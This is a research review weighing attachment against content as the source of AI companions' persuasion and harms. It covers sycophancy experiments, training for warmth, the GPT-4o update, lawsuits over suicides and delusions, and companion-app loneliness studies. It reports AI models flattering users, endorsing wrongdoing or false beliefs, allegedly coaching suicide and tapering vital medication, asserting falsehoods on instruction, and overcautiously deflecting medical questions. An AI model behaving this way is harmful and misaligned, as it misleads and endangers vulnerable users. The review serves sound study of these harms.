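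The push was also content, so this doesn't support the view that the relationship drives the effects. In one of the better strategies, the AI got people to plan how they would act, and in another it asked for small commitments before larger ones. Some kinds of information may help too. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, an AI that explained what a donation would achieve raised almost 15 pence more from each £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. Like the finding that most people say they follow an AI's personal advice, these results show that AI can influence behaviour, but they don't show that a bond is necessary.

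### Persuasion by an AI the user is attached to

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who talked to an AI once or a few times and had little or no bond with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for human persuaders. Messages between friends can be unusually effective, so an AI that persuades better than a stranger may not persuade better than someone the listener knows and trusts.

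*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) predicts that companions will be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know their users intimately and their users are attached to them. This is plausible, but there seems to be no experiment comparing how well an AI persuades people who are attached to it and people who are not. In the nearest evidence, Kirk and colleagues found that people became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month with a warm model, but not after a single conversation. Content may explain this result too, since the warm models talked as if they had feelings and experiences of their own.

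Some weaker evidence suggests that rapport matters. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people heard arguments about eating habits alongside an AI agent that acted as another listener. An icebreaker conversation beforehand increased attitude change when that agent was persuaded, but had no significant effect when it was not. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, so the conversations could show whether persuasion grows with familiarity. But its researchers randomised the model, not the strength of the bond.

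*Seeking With Sentiment* (Zhang and Sreepada, 2026) surveyed 900 Americans who used generative AI at least twice a week. Those who felt more attached to it trusted it more, especially if they knew little about AI. People who trusted it more used it more often for information on health, science, politics and personal matters. The survey did not measure persuasion, and people may become attached to an AI because they already trust it.

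Attachment could affect beliefs by determining how often people consult an AI, even if it doesn't make any single argument more convincing. Frequency may matter a great deal because the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Somebody who talks to a companion every day could hear the same claims again long before their effect fades. Experiments that give everyone the same number of conversations can't detect this effect of attachment, because participants can't choose to talk to the AI more often.

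## Do harms come from attachment or from what the model says?

Someone who talks to an AI every day could be harmed by their attachment to it or by what it says. If attachment is the cause, the user comes to depend on the AI, feels distressed without it and neglects people who could offer more, even if every reply is accurate and sensible. If content is the cause, the harm comes from bad replies, such as replies that support a delusion or a cruel decision. A single reply could then be enough, and users who feel no attachment to the AI would also be at risk.

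The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the attachment account some support, since warm models produced about one extra case for every 23 users in which liking fell and sadness rose. But those models probably also agreed with users more. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to change how much the AI agrees without changing how warm it is.

### Changing only the agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to answer this question in five studies with 3,075 US adults. Their sycophantic AI supported whatever view the user took, while their neutral AI presented several perspectives without taking a side. Two of the studies added a challenging AI, which questioned the user's views. All three AIs used GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone.

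The tone may still have differed slightly. Language models tend to agree with people even without being told to, so the researchers had the model edit the neutral AI's replies to remove validating language. That edit would remove "You're right to be angry", which is an endorsement, but perhaps also "It makes sense that you feel hurt", which is closer to sympathy.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with the sycophantic or the neutral AI and rated the support they received.

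| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from an AI (d) | How much higher they rated the sycophantic AI than the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (clarity about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

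Agreement from the AI mostly improved ratings of emotional and esteem support, which people mainly seek from friends and family. It made no detectable difference to how informative the AI seemed. Users can apparently feel cared for because an AI takes their side.

In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two AIs and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were small, but they appeared after one conversation.

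### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no AI to talk to, and the rest had 12 conversations with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. They chose from 16 topics, all about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support is most likely to matter in such situations, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

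People with the sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (d = 0.20). But they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03), so the AI did not replace time with friends.

The attachment account could still be right if dissatisfaction comes before withdrawal and three weeks is too short to see the withdrawal. But the satisfaction result needs replication, because the researchers had planned it only as an exploratory measure. Participants' emotional wellbeing did not differ between the AIs. The main effects also weren't concentrated among people with weaker social ties, as they might be if sycophantic AI mainly substituted for missing friends.

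In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the AI turned users against the people in their lives by taking the users' side in quarrels, which could explain the lower satisfaction. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral AI did, and they were no less willing to consider that person's perspective. Repeated conversations could still have this effect.

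Over the three weeks, participants in both the sycophantic and the neutral group felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. This feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the same feeling declined. The appeal of agreement may therefore last longer than the appeal of friendliness, although the two trials also used different models and schedules.

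In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled AIs and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to explain their choice by saying that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, so the result may show only which AI makes the best first impression.

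### Why the mediation is weaker evidence

The estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of the shift towards asking the AI for advice depends on two effects. The first is the effect of sycophancy on feeling understood, for which the evidence is good because the researchers randomly chose who got the sycophantic AI. The second is the effect of feeling understood on preferring the AI's advice. To estimate this, the researchers had to compare people who felt more understood with people who felt less understood, and those people may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who already liked chatbots might both feel understood by one and want its advice, even if feeling understood didn't cause the preference. The 59% estimate would then be too high.

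The problem is more serious for social satisfaction. The proposed mediator was the gap between how understood people felt by other humans and by the AI. This gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the drop by itself.

But the gap partly measures how people feel about their friends and family. Someone whose partner ignores them for a week will probably feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with their social life, whichever AI they use. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, so it seems to have narrowed the gap mainly by making the AI seem more understanding. But the link between the gap and satisfaction may come mainly from people's experiences with other humans.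 If so, sycophancy doesn't affect satisfaction by narrowing the gap.

Random assignment avoids this difficulty for the overall effects, because people who have inattentive partners or who like chatbots should have been about equally common in every group. We can therefore be fairly confident that the AI's replies changed people's preferences for advice, but less confident about how. A better test of the mechanism would vary understanding directly. One AI could summarise the user's position accurately but decline to endorse it, while another could endorse it but get the details wrong. If feeling understood is what matters, people should ask the accurate AI for advice more often.

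Even without such a test, the second study shows by random assignment that content can affect how people feel about the relationship, because changing how the AI responded to people's views made them experience it as more caring. So evidence that users feel close to an AI does not count against the view that content drives the effects, since they may feel close to it because of what it endorses.

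### Sycophancy after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues published the latest version of their work in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

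They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants talked to an AI for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. The table shows the effects of the sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

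| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The experiment on style varied content and manner in a two-by-two design. Replies were either sycophantic or not, and either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on either judgement, whether or not the reply was sycophantic. It also had no significant effect on people's desire to use the AI again, which sycophancy raised by 13%.

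A cold reply that told people they had done nothing wrong misled them about as much as a friendly one. For judgements made after a single reply, this is strong evidence for the content account. Warmth might still strengthen the effect of sycophancy somewhat. With about 400 people for each style, the experiment could reliably detect an average effect of style of about 0.2 standard deviations, but an interaction between style and sycophancy would have had to be about twice as large.

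Similarly, people trusted the reply more and were more willing to return when they thought a human had written it, but the label did not significantly change how the reply affected their judgement of the dispute. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

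The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to "dependence", but they measured only trust and the intention to return after one exchange, neither of which is the same as attachment. They also did not include a neutral AI for comparison, because participants in early tests often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in willingness to repair may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. The additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues fits this explanation, since sycophancy did not increase blame compared with a neutral AI, although blaming someone less is not the same as being willing to apologise.

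### Delusions, suicides and what the lawsuits allege

Nobody can ethically run an experiment that might cause a delusion or a suicide, so the evidence on the most severe harms comes from individual cases. Much of the public information about these cases comes from lawsuits, in which one side chooses which parts of the conversations to describe.

In an early case from 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. He had allegedly become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

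Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs then asked for their cases to be handled together with the Raines'. Their petition accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Five of the eight cases involve deaths, including those of two minors. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises. The table separates the two kinds of allegation.

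| Lawsuit | Alleged about attachment | Alleged about particular replies |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google | One boy became emotionally dependent on a chatbot character | The chatbot encouraged teenagers to kill themselves |
| Raine against OpenAI | ChatGPT isolated the teenager from his loved ones | ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" |
| The eight cases in the petition | Memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and constant availability fostered dependency | ChatGPT mirrored delusional beliefs or failed to challenge them, and missed signs of acute distress |
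| Eight states against OpenAI | Sycophancy and imitation of human emotion built dependency | Replies encouraged delusions, assisted with violence or suicide, and gave dangerous medical advice |

Harms from attachment and harms from content overlap. A chatbot can isolate a person only through what it writes, for example by discouraging them from confiding in their family, but the resulting harm is the loss of other relationships. Similarly, the lawyers list sycophancy among the features that create dependency, but it could also reinforce a delusion directly.

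Some allegations are mainly about content. Fortune (2025) reports on a lawsuit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued over ChatGPT replies that he says deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

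The clearest example of alleged harm from what a model says is in a lawsuit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the advice would have been just as dangerous to a first-time user with no attachment to ChatGPT.

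### What the cases can show about causes

The petition describes the people in all eight cases as having an "AI-related delusional disorder." This is the lawyers' term rather than a standard diagnosis, and it assumes the causal claim they have to prove. Someone developing a delusion may start talking to a chatbot for hours because they are already ill. The chatbot could then make the illness worse, or have no effect on it beyond leaving a written record.

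The number of lawsuits doesn't settle this either. According to the petition, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Some of them would have become delusional or died by suicide even if they had never used a chatbot. To know whether ChatGPT raised the risk, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

All eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms that began in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released and soon withdrew the GPT-4o update it later described as sycophantic. This timing is weak evidence for the content account, because GPT-4o was very widely used and the lawyers chose which cases to bring. The lawyers also blame the model's memory and human-like manner, so even a sudden rise in harm from GPT-4o would not show which feature was responsible.

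Lawyers may emphasise attachment in the lawsuits partly for strategic reasons. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, although the judge rejected that argument and let most of the Garcia family's claims proceed. Product liability law covers defective design, so lawyers have a reason to focus on features that look like design choices, such as memory, mannerisms and constant availability, rather than on particular sentences the chatbot produced.

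Both accounts may be correct in the same case. Attachment could keep a vulnerable person in conversation for weeks, and repeated endorsement could meanwhile strengthen a false belief. Researchers could partly test this with full conversation logs, much as the session-by-session studies did for the alliance. They could check whether a user's beliefs became more extreme after replies that endorsed them than after replies by the same model that did not. If beliefs grew equally extreme after both, the endorsements would be a less likely cause. This comparison would be more informative than a few quoted exchanges, although it would not be randomised, because the user's messages influence what the model writes.

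### Where the lawsuits stand

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed the Garcia case because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise it or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement therefore leaves open whether the boy's attachment, the chatbot's replies or something else led to his death.

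The cases against OpenAI are still in progress. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted the petition and coordinated 12 cases, the original eight and four added later. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son. The judge considered whether the state proceedings would resolve every claim. Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT caused any harm.

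By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Florida sued OpenAI in June and the eight states filed in October, so nine state courts then had similar claims from state governments.

Four more individuals and families sued in San Francisco in October. One was Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias had died. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, he blames particular ideas about suffering and human flourishing that he says ChatGPT led his son to believe. His case and the other families' were still before the court then.

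## What it means for training a model's character

Developers influence both how warm an assistant is and how readily it agrees with users. If they could adjust the two separately, they could keep the warmth and remove the endorsements that made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. Training experiments suggest that warmth and agreement often rise together, although researchers dispute how much of the problem comes from warmth itself.

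### How warmth enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing in many tones. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant, usually with example dialogues, ratings and written principles.

An example dialogue pairs a user's message with a good reply, and training makes that reply more probable. If the replies often acknowledge feelings, the model learns to do the same. It also learns anything else the replies have in common, such as rarely contradicting the user.

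To collect ratings, developers have a person or another AI compare two replies to the same message. A separate reward model then learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply that wins. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the friendlier of two otherwise equal replies. The friendlier reply then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the other.

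Training pushes the assistant towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of β, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the friendlier reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a model that originally gave each reply half the time would give the friendlier one about 98% of the time. Developers rarely train that far, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

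Developers can write principles for how the assistant should behave, have a model criticise and revise replies using those principles or judge which of two replies follows them better, and then train on the results. Anthropic uses both principles and human ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training towards the values in the company's constitution, and also mentions crowd workers who select the replies they prefer.

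Raters usually judge a single conversation, which favors friendly models more than longer use would. In the steering trial, the warm models' 11-point lead in engagement shrank to 4 points over the month. Suppose a brisk model had a steady 6-point advantage (an invented figure) for some other reason, such as clearer explanations. People who tried each model once would prefer the warm one by 5 points, but people who had used them for a month would prefer the brisk one by 2. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such short-term preferences may explain why current models are so sociable and sycophantic.

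Training on ratings can reward agreement as well as friendliness. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes evidence that replies matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training on those ratings can make a model less truthful. This fits the finding that more than half of people chose a sycophantic AI over a neutral and a challenging one.

### A survey of 100 models

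Kirk and colleagues also measured whether models have become more relationship-seeking. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. GPT-4.1 scored every reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10.

Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). At that rate, a model would typically score almost two points higher than one released two years earlier, which is a large change on a ten-point scale.

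The prompts came from a set written to test relationship-seeking, so the change may be smaller for everyday requests, such as recipes or code. The survey also can't show why scores rose. Ratings may have pushed models in this direction, or developers may have deliberately made them friendlier. The survey ends in 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

### Training five models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether changing a model's manner also changes its content. The experiments on rewritten replies were first posted in 2025, and this is the final version, published in *Nature*.

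Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, balanced across factual, technical, creative and other requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies. In the instructions published with the 2025 version, they told GPT-4o to preserve every fact while adding reassurance, an inclusive "we" and the style of a trusted friend, and to validate users' feelings. Validation is closer to endorsement than a gentle tone is, so the models may have learned some agreement directly from the rewritten replies.

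The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on these conversations. They compared each trained model with its original version on four sets of questions with verifiable answers.

| Question set | What it tests | Increase in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
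| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and tasks. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract is well above this average and isn't a good guide to the effect on plain questions.

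The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When a user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

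A developer who tests a model only on plain questions would therefore underestimate the problem, particularly for an assistant that people turn to when they are unhappy. Standard tests could miss it altogether. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

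Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals to 13 points below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

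This is good evidence that retraining alone did not cause the errors in those three models. It is weaker evidence that tone alone caused them, because warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. Reply length explains little of the effect, since adjusting for it reduced the average only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Putting the warm instructions in a system prompt instead of retraining the models also produced errors, though fewer and less consistently.

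### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment also needed a comparison with models retrained on the same conversations, but with the original replies. They made this comparison with three models of about eight billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source.

Judging by the published scores, training on the unaltered replies lowered results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by an average of 6.3 points, about as much as training on the warm ones (5.9 points). Shi and colleagues think the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

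The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on their larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any retraining, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the new replies encourage errors. Training Qwen-2.5-32B or GPT-4o on unaltered replies would help settle this.

Shi and colleagues also found that emotion had a less consistent effect. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions made all six model versions they tested more honest on one test, but made five of the six less accurate in medical reasoning. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it was sometimes too cautious, rather than too agreeable, and directed users to crisis services instead of answering a medical question.

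### Keeping the warmth without the errors

One remedy is to match the tone to the task. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples. The replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They compared training on this set with training on only warm replies.

The three models trained to match their tone to the task scored 7, 15 and 29 points higher than their uniformly warm counterparts on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. So uniform warmth had a drawback even in a paper that mostly defends warmth. But matching the tone did not eliminate sycophancy, since the Llama model still sided with the user on about 90% of the questions that tested for it. Uniformly warm training also produced the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18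 comparisons, so developers who match tone to the task may have to give up some warmth.

Another remedy is to show the model how to be warm without giving in. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote users' messages to be blunter and more sceptical, and paired them with warm, calming replies. Models trained on these dialogues complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warm training, and still sounded warmer than the original models. The study did not test how models respond to false beliefs, but the same method might teach a model to disagree kindly.

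There is also evidence that warmth doesn't have to make a model more agreeable to users' opinions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 models whose weights anyone can download. The agreeable persona made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but had little effect on others. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced sycophancy by switching off certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between parts of a text. Factual accuracy stayed largely intact. Researchers would still need to check whether such a change makes a model colder.

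Developers can also correct the content directly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the situations that tended to produce sycophantic replies and used them to create artificial training conversations. Opus 4.7, the model trained on them, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so the new conversations may not explain all of the improvement.

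### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

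The new version had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The episode fits the idea that training on immediate approval rewards agreement. However, the update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, and it gives little evidence about whether a warmer tone was responsible.

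OpenAI later let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and other large providers have begun to offer a choice between friendly and more professional manners, according to Kirk and colleagues. Such settings accommodate different tastes, but users may choose a tone for its immediate appeal, just as raters do. If a setting works through a system prompt, it could also change the accuracy of the replies, so developers should test each option for errors and sycophancy.

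### What developers aim for

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Their aims are similar on four points.

- **Care:** OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", while Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Anthropic also asks Claude to respond with empathy when people seek emotional support.
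- **Candour:** The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 rules out even white lies. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to flatter users or change its position just to agree with them.
- **Reliance:** Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and wants Claude to care whether people who come to it for support have other sources of support too. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.
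- **Engagement:** Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the reason they return to a friend who cares about them, which is that it does them good. OpenAI asks for an engaging manner, but its guidance on isolation limits how far an assistant should go to keep someone talking.

The goals in both documents therefore include care and candour, but not attachment. A model can still fail to meet those goals if another part of its training rewards conflicting behaviour, as happened with GPT-4o. Tests of the finished model are therefore better evidence of how it behaves than statements of intent.

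Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 found that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert low-harm falsehoods. The contents page of the Mythos 5.1 system card lists tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and an audit covering character traits and misleading users, but no separate test of emotional reliance. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. Good results on suicide and self-harm matter, but they don't show whether an ordinary user will be miserable without the model after a month.

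### What each position recommends

If the relationship drives the effects, a developer should make the bond a priority by training a consistent, caring character and measuring whether users are less lonely or distressed after several weeks. The developer might not want to maximize warmth, since the warmest model in the steering trial produced less attachment than the moderately warm one.

If content drives the effects, the developer should focus on whether replies are correct and useful, and whether they challenge bad ideas. A pleasant manner would still matter, because people may not return to an assistant they dislike. But higher ratings for warmth would not be evidence that the assistant helps anyone.

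If the effect of warmth depends on what the model says, the developer has to test the two together, for example by writing both warm and plain versions of replies that correct a false belief and replies that endorse it. Training could then include many examples of warm correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists, who have to disagree with people without losing their trust.

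None of the three positions gives a developer a reason to reward false agreement. Even Bordin's alliance includes goals and tasks, and an assistant that always gives in contributes little to either. All three positions also support following users for weeks and making sure that accuracy tests include sad users with mistaken beliefs.

They disagree more about claims of friendship. Suppose the user who has slept badly since a divorce says they have stopped answering their friends. A developer on any side could accept a reply that acknowledges how hard the past few months have been and then questions cutting the friends off. Some relationship theorists might also want the assistant to add "I was worried about you last night" if it helped the user feel cared for. A content theorist would object that the assistant probably wasn't worried. The steering trial gives developers a practical reason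 to leave the sentence out, since models that made such claims increased users' attachment without improving their emotional health.

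## What it means for companion products

If the relationship view holds anywhere, it should hold for companion products, because much of what their customers pay for is claims like "I was worried about you last night". An ordinary assistant can do its job without such claims. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) quotes an advertisement for the companion app Replika, which is "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you".

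Many customers seem to want relief from loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Those reviewers rated Replika higher than the others did, but people whom the app had made lonelier may have deleted it, so experiments are a better guide to its effect on loneliness.

### Relief after a conversation

In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity.

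| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, even though people knew it was an AI. But the groups were small, and the other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, which is a low standard for human company.

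A longer experiment compared 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day with 362 who only reported their loneliness. Over seven days, loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them (d = 0.20). But the relief does not seem to have accumulated, and by the next day the companion's users were apparently about as lonely as the other group. The published coefficients imply that loneliness before each conversation fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 in the group without a companion.

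To find out what produced the relief, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots based on GPT-4. The first was a caring companion called Jessie, the second was a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid personal interaction, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard (0 to 100) | Perceived performance (0 to 100) |
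|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did (d = 0.38). Feeling heard (similar to "feeling understood" in earlier sections) statistically accounted for 6.1 of those points. Perceived performance, such as keeping track of the conversation, probably accounted for 1.2. The paper lists 2.7 for performance here and 1.2 in the comparison with the limited chatbot, but these figures seem to be swapped. In this kind of model, a larger gap in performance must produce a larger effect, and the companion's lead in performance was much larger over the limited chatbot than over the assistant.

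This is the best experimental support for the relationship view among companion products, at least for how people feel right after a conversation. But warmth may not have been responsible, because the instructions also changed the content. A companion that asks about someone's day gives them more to talk about than an assistant that sticks to tasks. A plain-spoken assistant that asked the same questions might also have made people feel heard.

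The benefit does not seem to come only from putting problems into words. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports a further experiment in which neither self-disclosure nor distraction fully explained the benefit.

### What Character.AI users report

People who use companions for months seem to fare worse. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship.

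People who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. But heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the amount of use can't fully explain the difference.

People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, a small social network should have been less closely linked to low well-being among people who used them as companions. There was no evidence of this in the survey. But a single survey can't show whether the chatbots lowered people's well-being or whether unhappy people sought them out.

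Many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that companions lower well-being mainly by displacing human contact.

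Surveying the same people twice can show which of some events came first. People who reported intensive chatbot use in the first survey were more likely to use chatbots for companionship a year later, so some users may drift into companionship without having looked for it. The researchers could also adjust for how happy people were at the start, which isn't possible with a single survey.

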